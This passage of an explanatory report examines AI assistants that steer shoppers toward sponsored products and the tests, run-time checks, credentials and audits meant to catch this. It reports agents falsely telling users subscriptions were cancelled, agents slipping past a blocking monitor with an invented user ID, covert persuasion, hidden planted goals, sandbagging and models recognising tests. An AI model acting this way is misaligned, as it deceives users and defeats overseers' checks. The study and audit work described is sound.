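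The researchers tested the four requests only on flights. A table of payday lenders would not help someone desperate for money, who isn't comparing equivalent products. In the loan test, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and for phrases such as "payday loan", which would also catch warnings against the lenders. They checked 30 replies by hand and put such errors below 2%, but a sample of 30 with no errors is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Even with that many errors, the rate of promotion would be very high.

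Safety training can help deal with harmful products, as the example of Claude 4.5 Opus shows, but it is not the only control, contrary to what Maier and colleagues conclude. The operator can also turn down the lender's money, and a regulator can forbid the promotion.

### What shoppers notice

In all these experiments a program played the customer, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied real people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so a person who chose blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

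Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others chatted with one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked whether the system had favoured any books, and which. The scores in the last column are the share of named books that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who saw no bias.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
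|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The chat format alone made little difference, but the results changed greatly with all five models when the researchers told them to persuade. The models rarely made things up. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, tailored the description to the reader, and raised doubts about the alternatives or described them flatly. Readers were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives, but the researchers did not control which techniques a model used, so they can't be sure the disparagement caused the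 choice.

Labels are the usual remedy for hidden advertising, but they had little effect in this study. Warning people beforehand and labelling every sponsored book lowered the share who chose one by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a smaller effect. The results do rule out the possibility that labels would return people to the choices they made without persuasion.

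In the simple model of steering, an operator profits from a steered sale as long as few enough users notice and leave. These results help estimate how many notice. When the AI model hid its intent, 14.6% of people said they had noticed any bias. If all of them would leave and the operator earns an extra $30 per steered sale, steering would pay only if losing a customer cost less than about $205. If just a third of them would leave, that limit would rise to about $616. Real customers are not surveyed about whether the shop was biased, so fewer might notice on a single visit, but more might notice over many visits.

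Operators may have less to gain from hiding the persuasion than one would expect, however. Compared with the neutral chat, open persuasion produced 34 more sponsored choices per 100 people, while hidden persuasion produced only 14 more. The share of people who noticed a bias fell by much less, from 22.3% with open persuasion to 14.6% with hidden persuasion.

It is also unclear how much these shoppers lost, because the experiment measured steering much better than harm. Each could trade the chosen book for a dollar, and only 30% to 39% of each group kept it. Shoppers the model had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the rest. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by around 5 points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group, so most of those who had first kept a book still did. The persuaded shoppers therefore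 seem to have valued their books about as much as the others did. That makes sense, since the sponsored books were drawn at random from lists of well-liked titles and cost no more than the others, whereas a shopper steered to a flight at twice the price would lose more.

### Steering by role, question and tool

Users increasingly have AI agents shop for them, so the agents now see the ads. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise several experiments in which a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to pick a product. In September 2026 Davood Wadi and Yu Ma reported that this effect weakened when the system prompt said that the agent worked for a booking platform. The role assigned to an agent can therefore change its choices even if nobody tells it which product to favour. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) found that agents look at more of the listings than human shoppers do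 and are less deterred by a low rank, so paying for a high position on a list may have less effect on agents than on people.

An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives the example of two pairs of headphones with equally good batteries. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort matters more than battery life, and two shoppers both truthfully answer that it does. It recommends the comfortable pair to both. This is the right choice for one shopper, but the other cares most about the third feature, which the assistant never mentioned.

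Li tested this with simulated shoppers in 40 cases. GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions, and a separate recommender, which did not know which product was sponsored, made the choice. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. This rate did not change when GPT-6 Sol was told that the platform would profit from that product but was asked to stay helpful. When GPT-6 Sol was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the rate rose to 70%, and the simulated shopper was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

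The mild instruction's failure counts against the idea that any mention of money biases a model. But the cases were few and very similar, and the shoppers' preferences were invented. The more lasting lesson is that this kind of bias can be hard to detect. Another model reviewed 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers, because the bias lay in a question the assistant had not asked.

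Ads can also reach an agent through the tools it uses. Many agents call outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a model query sources such as a shop's catalogue. The service returns text, which may include sponsored items, and the model selects what to pass on. The sponsor pays whoever runs the tool, so the company that runs the agent may have no part in this.

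In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in 101,363 publicly accessible MCP services and found signs of them in only 579, or 0.57%. The survey excluded services that require a login, so the true number is higher. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads found were explicitly labelled, and almost two thirds of the links hid where they led. When a query on the same subject signalled an intention to buy, the ads changed but the labelling did not improve. The researchers propose tagging each paid item in a standard format that the user's software can display whatever the model writes. This would at least stop a model from dropping the label, though labels did little to protect people in the bookshop experiment.

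### From simulated shops to real ones

Among these studies, only the MCP survey and the audit of ChatGPT's ads provide field evidence. In the experiments, researchers wrote the instructions themselves and measured whether models followed them. The results show that an operator could steer customers with a sentence or two in a prompt and that most customers would not notice, but they don't show how many operators do this. A booking site may have no such sentence in its prompt, and OpenAI's stated rules would forbid one in ChatGPT.

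The experiments may also overstate how much an operator could influence real customers, who can open another website and compare prices, which the simulated ones could not do. They may understate it because an operator could give a firm order instead of a suggestion, train the preference into the model, or match sponsored products to each customer's tastes. Wu, Maier, Salvi and their colleagues used models released by the spring of 2026, and models of the same age differed so much that today's leading models may not behave like any of them.

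Shopping websites offer a rough comparison. A 2019 survey of about 11,000 of them, cited in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that 11% used designs that push users into choices against their interests. The rate for AI assistants may be higher or lower, but it would be surprising if no operator used an assistant to steer users this way, since doing so is cheaper and harder to see than manipulative web design.

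Companies' own figures are not enough to answer this question. In March OpenAI reported that its ads had not changed its measures of consumer trust, which is reassuring about ads that people can see. But participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment rated every kind of chat above the search page, even the chats that steered them, so a company could steer its users a good deal before a measure of trust began to fall.

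## What can be checked before and while a system acts?

A traveller asks an AI agent to buy a refundable plane ticket under $900 for a flight that arrives before noon. The agent buys one for $880 from an airline that pays the booking site a commission, although an equally good ticket costs $560. The $880 ticket meets all three requirements, so a program that checks the purchase against them will approve it, even though the traveller paid $320 more than necessary.

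*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification, and the purchase passes that check. *Validation* means checking that the specification is what people want. The purchase fails this second check because the specification left out the low price, which the traveller also wanted but took for granted. The Ombudsman's review of Robodebt likewise included verification but not validation.

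Engineers have four main ways to check or limit what a system does.

| Method | What it can establish | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The system behaved acceptably in the situations tried | The tests resemble real use, and testers can recognise a bad result |
| Formal proof | A program follows its specification in every case the proof covers | The specification is right, and the surrounding hardware and software work as described |
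| Run-time checks | No action that breaks a written rule goes through | Every action passes through the checker, which has the data to apply the rule |
| Limited authority | The agent cannot do what it has no permission to do | Other services enforce the limits, and someone has set them tightly enough |

### Testing a range of situations

Coverage-driven verification, which Yoav Hollander helped to originate, is a way of choosing tests when there are too many situations to try them all. Testers first list the dimensions along which situations differ. For a ticket-buying agent, these might include how many tickets qualify, whether one has a sponsor, where the refund terms appear and whether the user changes their mind halfway. A program then generates combinations of these, checks the agent's behaviour in each and records which it has covered, so that testers can aim the next tests at the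 gaps. Ten dimensions with four values each give more than a million combinations, so testers can try only a sample, but they can make sure that the most important values occur together in it.

Hollander's essay for Foretellix applies this to an imaginary medical system that is careful only when a doctor is present, because the severe cases in its training usually involved a doctor. If one case in 1,000 is severe and has no doctor present, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of including no such case. Testers who listed severity and the doctor's presence as separate dimensions would notice the missing combination and add it deliberately.

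If an agent makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests that resemble real use, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 mistakes over a million bookings. The tests also cannot cover a factor that nobody thought to include, such as the size of the inbox in Summer Yue's trial.

Each company that builds on a model has to test it again. In Hollander's example, a laboratory trains a general model, a company turns it into a medical system, and a hospital adapts that system to its own needs. The company's further training may weaken behaviour the laboratory had tested, and the hospital may use the system in situations neither of the others considered.

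Testing can also help with validation, because people who see an unexpected result may realize they left something out of the specification. A tester who saw the $880 purchase next to the $560 ticket would probably object, even though no written rule forbade it. Hollander expects the specifications of capable AI systems to start with little detail and grow mostly through such discoveries.

*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) used similar systematic tests on agents that book and buy things for a user. Each simulated situation had an ordinary version and nine variants that each changed one thing, such as adding a sponsored listing. To succeed, an agent had to make the right purchase, protect the user's personal details, ask for approval when required and report truthfully. The 17 open-weight models succeeded in 2% to 82% of bookings.

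Some of the results would have been hard to guess. When the site moved a more expensive option to the top and labelled it as sponsored, its share of the agents' bookings rose only from 11% to 12%. But when a form included two unnecessary fields marked "recommended", the share of sessions in which the agent sent a personal detail the service didn't need rose from 2.4% to 58%. Because each version changed one thing, Liu could attribute the difference to that change, but this design would miss a failure that occurs only when two of these pressures coincide.

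### Proving that a program follows its rules

A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification in every case. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed one for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). The proof shows that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code always behave as specified, which rules out many common kinds of crash and security hole. It assumed that the hardware, some low-level code and the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions, worked correctly. It also could not show that the specification matched what users want from a kernel.

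Nobody has a comparable proof for a language model's choices. Proving that the code running the model is correct would not be enough, because the same code produces both good and bad recommendations. A proof about the recommendations would need an exact statement of the right answer to every possible request, and nobody knows how to write one.

An agent's plan is easier to prove things about than the model that wrote it. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system in which a language model writes its plan in a simple programming language and an automatic prover checks it before the agent acts. One rule in their airline example is that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

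*∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true*

This means that before every cancellation *c* there must be a check *c′* of the same reservation confirming that the passenger has not flown any part of it.

Suppose the model plans to look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and otherwise refuse. The prover, Dafny, examines every path through the plan and rejects it because one path leads to the cancellation without a check on whether the passenger has flown. The model then has to repair the plan. The error has done no harm because the agent has not yet touched the booking.

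Dafny also checks that a plan cannot get stuck. If a plan cancelled bookings less than 24 hours old and refused those more than 24 hours old, it would have no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, so Dafny would reject it.

In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed number of attempts when the model could reuse ready-made plans for common procedures, compared with 38 of 60 when it could not. Soteria also checks each action as the agent attempts it, because the language model carrying out a proved plan may depart from it.

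### Checking each action

A run-time check is a separate program between the agent and its tools. Soteria's version adds each action the agent proposes to the record of everything it has done so far, and blocks the action if the resulting record would break a rule. The agent can then consult its plan for another way to finish the task. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models He and colleagues tested.

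| Simulated tasks | Rule violations without and with Soteria | Tasks completed with no violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline requests | 11 → 0 | 52% → 88% | $0.32 → $0.80 |
| 114 shop requests | 17 → 0 | 46.5% → 90.4% | $0.37 → $0.64 |
| 43 tasks with files and documents | 34 → 0 | 11.6% → 18.6% | $0.97 → $0.43 |

Violations also fell to zero with the other three models. This is less surprising given that the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the program enforced. They had used a language model to draft these rules from written policies and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours for each set of tasks. They still found wrong or missing rules while going through the results, and corrected them.

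The increase in completed tasks is better evidence that the system is useful. On the file tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% with Soteria, compared with 30.2% without it if one ignores the violations. The rules for these tasks included reading a file back after writing it, so a user might have been happy with some of the work that broke the rules.

Most of the reduction in violations came from checking actions at run time. On the airline tasks, proving the plans cut GPT-5.4-mini's violations only from 13 to 10 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 27 to 24, while the run-time check brought both to zero. But a program that checks one action at a time cannot ensure that the agent takes a later step, such as reading the file back, which a plan can include. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that run-time monitors offer guarantees for only one step or a short sequence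 of steps.

Much simpler checks can also help. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four small programs, called gates, that compare a proposed change to an airline booking with the airline's records. GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 attempts without the gates and 42.0% with them. A larger repeat gave almost the same improvement. In 78% of the failures without gates, the booking ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

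In one task, a customer gives the agent false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 combinations of model and settings, while those without gates did so in at most one. The gate works because it checks the reservation itself rather than relying on what the customer says.

The gates varied greatly in quality. The one for cancellations blocked 161 actions, all correctly. The one for baggage blocked 42, but 40 of those were legitimate, so with real customers the airline would have refused changes they were entitled to make. The checks therefore need testing as much as the agent does. Reddy and colleagues chose to let an action through if its gate crashed. This avoids refusing customers because of a bug, but it also leaves the action unchecked.

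Gates work only for rules that a program can apply to recorded facts. A program can calculate whether a booking is less than 24 hours old, but not whether a family emergency deserves an exception. Gates also add little where the tools already refuse forbidden actions. On a set of shop tasks with such tools, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, although a bug in a gate explains much of it.

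*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested a similar set of gates on tasks from the same collection but found no significant effect. Blocking one unsafe action also doesn't ensure that the agent's next attempt will be safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that, after a monitor blocked them, found another unsafe route or got past an identity check with an invented user ID.

Where no exact rule exists, an operator can have another AI model judge each action, but such judges make mistakes. When He and colleagues used a judge with Claude Opus 4.6, the model committed 11 violations on the airline tasks, the same number as without a judge. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

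### Limiting what an agent may do

People often give an agent their own password. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that the agent then looks like the user to a bank or shop. The bank does not know that an agent is acting or what the user allowed, so it cannot refuse a request that goes beyond that permission. If something goes wrong, its records do not show who was responsible.

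A task-scoped credential is a digital key that works for one job and a limited time, and that the user can revoke. The traveller's agent might get a key that allows one payment of up to $900 to an airline before midnight. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into ordering gift cards, the payment would still fail. A key that let Yue's agent read and label emails but not delete them would have protected her inbox even after the agent lost her instruction.

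Much of the technology for limiting an agent's access already exists. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing their password. But developers often give agents permanent keys with broad access because this is the fastest way to get something working, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, and anyone who finds one can use it. The Model Context Protocol supports OAuth, but authorization is still optional.

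Signed mandates add a record of what the user agreed to. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. A user who is present signs for a specific basket and price. If the agent will buy something later on its own, the user signs the conditions in advance, such as a price limit. The digital signature lets the shop and the payment company confirm that the user accepted these terms and that nobody has altered them. It does not show that the purchase was a good one, since a traveller who signed for a refundable morning flight under $900 has authorised the $880 ticket even if it was a poor choice.

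The system can ask the user before taking steps that are hard to undo, such as making large payments. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require this by law for certain high-stakes actions, but not for every step, since an agent that always asks saves its user little work. NIST also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who get too many requests click "allow" without reading, just to keep the agent moving. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one.

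Leaving the agent to decide when to ask does not work well either. In Liu's tests, the user had told the agent to ask before sharing two personal details, but in 22% of ordinary sessions the agents sent one without asking. When the user's notes said the user was undecided about a requirement and wanted to be consulted, the agents asked only 46% of the time. Models that performed better overall tended to ask fewer unnecessary questions, so asking more often is not in itself a sign of care. It is safer for the bank or the email service to require approval than to rely on the model to request it.

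The user also needs a reliable record of what happened. In another of Liu's tests, agents had to cancel subscriptions on sites that made cancelling difficult. They failed in 440 sessions, and in 184 of these they told the user that the subscription was cancelled. One very small model made more than half of these false reports, but six others also made some. A confirmation sent directly by the company would be better evidence than the agent's report.

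Standards for agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026 NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task and how to revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 responses. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital keys that apps and agents present to other services.

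In October Harold Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Each agent would have its own identity, which others could trace to whoever launched it. Its access would be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it could not alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. A practical guide with working examples is still to come, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

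These are principles and guidance, which companies may ignore. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner, the AI AGENT Act, would direct NIST to develop protocols for credentials that expire and can be revoked. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that the bill would not require companies to adopt the protocols.

### The missing $560 ticket

The traveller could prevent the $880 purchase with a fourth rule: buy the cheapest ticket that meets the other requirements. If *L* is the list of tickets that the booking site supplies, a ticket *t* passes when it meets the three original requirements and

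*price(t) ≤ price(s)* for every ticket *s* in *L* that also meets them.

A run-time check can easily apply this rule, and it probably should not rely on the model to do so. The users in Liu's tests gave their agents this kind of rule, and every option was on the page. A conventional program that followed the rule made the right choice every time, but the models did so in only 13% to 93% of ordinary sessions. They sometimes bought the cheapest item even though it lacked something the user required, or bought a more expensive one with better ratings.

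The rule may still not be quite what the traveller wants. A refundable $540 ticket with a nine-hour wait between flights and an 11 a.m. arrival would satisfy it, but the traveller might prefer to pay $20 more to avoid the wait. They can add a limit on waiting time only if they think of it.

A further problem is that the check depends on the operator's list.

| Refundable morning tickets on the list | Result if the agent tries to buy the $880 ticket |
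|---|---|
| $560, $880 and $930 | The check blocks it, because $560 is less than $880 |
| $880 and $930 | The check approves it as the cheapest match |

A booking site that earns a commission on an $880 ticket can leave out a $560 one. A formal proof would not reveal the omission, because it relies on a description of what the search tool returns, and that description may not require the tool to return every available ticket. A scoped credential would allow the payment, and a signed mandate would confirm that the traveller had authorised it. Asking the traveller for approval would not help either, if they saw only the $880 ticket and a $930 one.

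The traveller's own software could search another site or ask the airlines directly, and stop the purchase if it found a cheaper match. This takes time, and the other site may have sponsors too. But the booking site's records would show only that the agent had bought the cheapest qualifying ticket on the list, so someone has to look elsewhere to find the $560 ticket.

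## How can outsiders find out whose interests a service serves?

The booking site that left out the $560 ticket may have fully complied with its published specification. The traveller cannot tell from one purchase whether the site omitted the ticket because of the commission, a bug or a fare that arrived late from the airline. Comparing thousands of purchases might reveal the cause, but only the site can see them all.

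An audit, an examination by someone outside the team that built the system, has to get around this. Auditors can make their own purchases, ask the operator to prove how it reached its decisions, or ask to inspect the system.

### Matched requests

Researchers tried the first approach on people before they tried it on software. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1991 study in which testers bargained for new cars. Women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men even when they used the same strategy. A buyer could not have discovered this from one visit to a dealer.

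A behavioural audit of a booking assistant works in the same way. A consumer group might suspect that the assistant recommends a partner hotel more often when the traveller seems rich. It sends many copies of one request, identical except that a coin toss decides whether each copy describes the traveller as a surgeon or a cleaner. If the assistant recommends the partner hotel to the surgeons more often than chance can explain, the stated occupation is the cause.

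The number of copies depends on how small a difference the group wants to detect. If the true rates are *p₁* and *p₂*, each group needs about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²*

requests. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power). For rates of 60% and 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 requests per group. With only 20 per group, the audit would miss the difference about nine times in ten. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 per group, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

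The formula assumes the requests are independent. If the group sends each question three times and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, it needs twice as many requests, or 770 per group.

Even if the assistant recommends the partner hotel to surgeons and cleaners at equal rates, it may be favouring that hotel with everyone. Only the operator can test for this, by varying the commission. In the sponsorship experiments, the researchers could do so because they had built the booking site themselves. An outsider can compare recommendations before and after a hotel becomes a partner, but its prices or reviews may have changed at the same time.

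The operator could find out whether commissions influence its service by ignoring them for a random half of its users. Meta and X have run similar experiments on their own feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) rates such experiments as the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but notes that they are rare and happen only when the platform chooses.

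### An audit of live chatbots

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues audited the product advice that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews in Google Search give consumers, in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. They took 117 shopping questions that people had typed to a chatbot and sent each one three times. Every chatbot session used a fresh browser with no login or history and appeared to come from a home in the Netherlands. Moments after sending each question to a chatbot, they sent the same question through the company's API, the connection that software developers use.

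| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person ("my pick is…") | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called some product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |

The percentages cover answers that named at least one product or brand. When questions were repeated, 27% to 40% of them, depending on the service, got an answer that called something "the best" on one attempt but not on another. One user's screenshot is therefore poor evidence of what a chatbot usually recommends.

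The comparison with the API matters most for other auditors, because those who test only the API, which is cheaper and easier, may be examining something that consumers never see. The researchers measured overlap as the number of websites two answers both cite, divided by the number that either cites. Two answers that each cite ten websites, two of them shared, would score 2/18, or 11%. The average overlap between the consumer version and the API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Part of the gap may come from using different models, because ChatGPT does not show logged-out users which model is answering.

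The audit shows how much an answer varies, but it did not test whether the answers favoured OpenAI, Google or their advertisers. An auditor looking for favouritism would have to distinguish the effect of a commission from that variation.

Auditors' own mistakes can also produce false findings, as the faults in the replication of the sponsorship experiments showed. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafés and bars, at first found that businesses listed by a third-party data provider had 1.7 times the odds of being recommended. But the program had failed to match some business names, and the effect disappeared once the researchers corrected this.

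Limited access to the platform also constrains audits. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, used simulated accounts, which a platform may ban if it detects them. The accounts needed constant supervision and costly computing, so the study covered four topics in one location over ten days.

Even a successful behavioural audit may not show why a service behaves as it does. Kroll and colleagues describe a study in which changing a user's stated gender changed the job advertisements the user saw. The researchers could show that gender caused the change, but not how. An operator accused of steering users to a partner hotel could reply that its assistant recommends the hotel because guests like it.

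### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

An operator may have a fair reason to keep its ranking rule secret, since hotels would exploit a published rule. Kroll and colleagues describe how the operator could still prove that it fixed the rule in advance and used the same one for everybody.

The first step is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. The booking site runs its rule and a long random number, called the opening key, through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code. It publishes the code on a known date. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the site cannot find a different rule and key that produce the same code. If a court later demands the rule, the site hands over the rule and the key, and the court recomputes the code. A match proves that the site has not changed the rule since that date.

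A site could still seal an empty envelope or claim to have lost the key. The court would then know that the site had misbehaved but not what the site had hidden, though the court could punish it and assume the worst.

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes much of this problem, because it lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. In a textbook illustration, one person tries to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, identical except for colour, are different. The friend doubts it. He shows the balls, hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. The other person then says whether he swapped them. Someone who saw no difference would guess right half the time, and would get 20 rounds right only about once in a million tries. The friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but does not learn which ball is which colour.

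For automated decisions, the operator makes cryptographic commitments *A* to its rule, *B* to the data in a particular case, and *C* to the outcome. It then publishes a proof that applying the rule in *A* to the data in *B* gives the outcome in *C*. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the rule or the customer's data. If every customer's proof refers to the same *A*, the operator used one rule for all of them.

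Kroll and colleagues call this property procedural regularity, and say that it does not make the rule a good one. For example, Schwab could have committed to its cash allocation in 2015 and validly proved that it applied that allocation to every account, and the bank would still have earned its income from the cash.

These proofs can also cover particular properties of a rule. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a proof that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. A booking site could likewise prove that its recommendation would have been the same with the commission set to zero, which comes much closer to what the traveller wants to know. But the site could still produce this proof if it replaced the commission in its rule with a "partner quality" score that is high for hotels that pay. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), a reply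 to Kroll and colleagues, the law professor Pauline Kim similarly argues that technical tools cannot guarantee the absence of bias, because its causes often lie in society and not in the code.

### Showing what code is running

Another technique, *remote attestation*, shows which program a distant computer is running. The computer needs a chip that holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the program starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the code. The traveller's software then sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs both the number and the fingerprint. The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. If the signature is genuine and the fingerprint matches a version of the code that independent experts have read, the traveller knows that the site is running that version.

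This check works only if the chip's maker is trustworthy and nobody has extracted the key. The fingerprint must also cover everything that affects the answer. For a language model, that includes the weights and the system prompt, since an operator could otherwise run an approved model and add a sentence to the prompt favoring partner hotels.

| What the booking site does | Commitments and proofs | Attestation |
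|---|---|---|
| Uses a special rule for one customer | Detect it | Detects it if the special rule is outside the approved code |
| Changes the rule after a complaint | Detect it | Detects it if the rule is part of the fingerprint |
| Gives every partner hotel a bonus | Do not detect it, unless the site must also prove that commissions have no effect | Does not detect it, but experts who read the code might |
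| Leaves the $560 ticket out of the data | Do not detect it | Does not detect it |

Neither technique shows whether the rule is fair to the user. They are most useful against an operator whose software doesn't match its claims, such as Betterment, which advertised daily scans but ran them every other day. They also have to be designed into the system, and Kroll and colleagues warn that the proofs can be too inefficient for some uses. An operator with something to hide has little reason to include them unless a law or a large customer requires it.

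### Searching a model for a planted goal

Auditors cannot find a trained model's preferences by reading its code. Researchers can test other methods by planting a goal in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers reported such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the supposed quirks of the programs that score AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because a scorer was said to rate such recipes higher. The model did not disclose this when asked. Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

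Outside auditors of a commercial assistant usually have only the access that the fourth team had, though one team's failure does not prove that the task is impossible from outside. The planted goal was also unusual, and documents in the training data described the quirks openly, which helped the teams that could search that data. A preference for one hotel chain might be easier to find, because the name would keep coming up, or harder, if no document mentioned the preference.

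Later in 2025 Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. An agent working alone found the goal in 13% of attempts, and combining the results of many separate investigations raised this to 42%. Today's agents are far more capable and may do better. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025) describes a harder exercise. One team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell them from models that were simply weaker.

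### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests. The software detected a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

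A booking site could do something similar if it detected hundreds of nearly identical requests from one address. Auditors therefore have good reason to use real people's questions and home internet connections, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did.

A language model may recognise a test by itself, so nobody has to write the cheating software. Models may do so more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's account of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor.

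A model that is aware of being tested can look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models with better scores also tended to behave better in real use. They are less reliable for estimating how often a model will misbehave, and an auditor cannot assume that the true rate is higher or lower than the test result.

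### Reviewers who depend on the company

If outside tests can mislead, auditors need access to more of the company's internal information. The most developed examples in AI concern catastrophic risk rather than commissions, but they show what happens when a company decides how much to reveal.

In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and did not investigate independently. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

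METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

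METR got much more access for two reviews in November, including internal data and interviews with staff. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers cannot check how it reached them from the evidence.

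ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this drawback. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Both reasons may be sound, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same ones.

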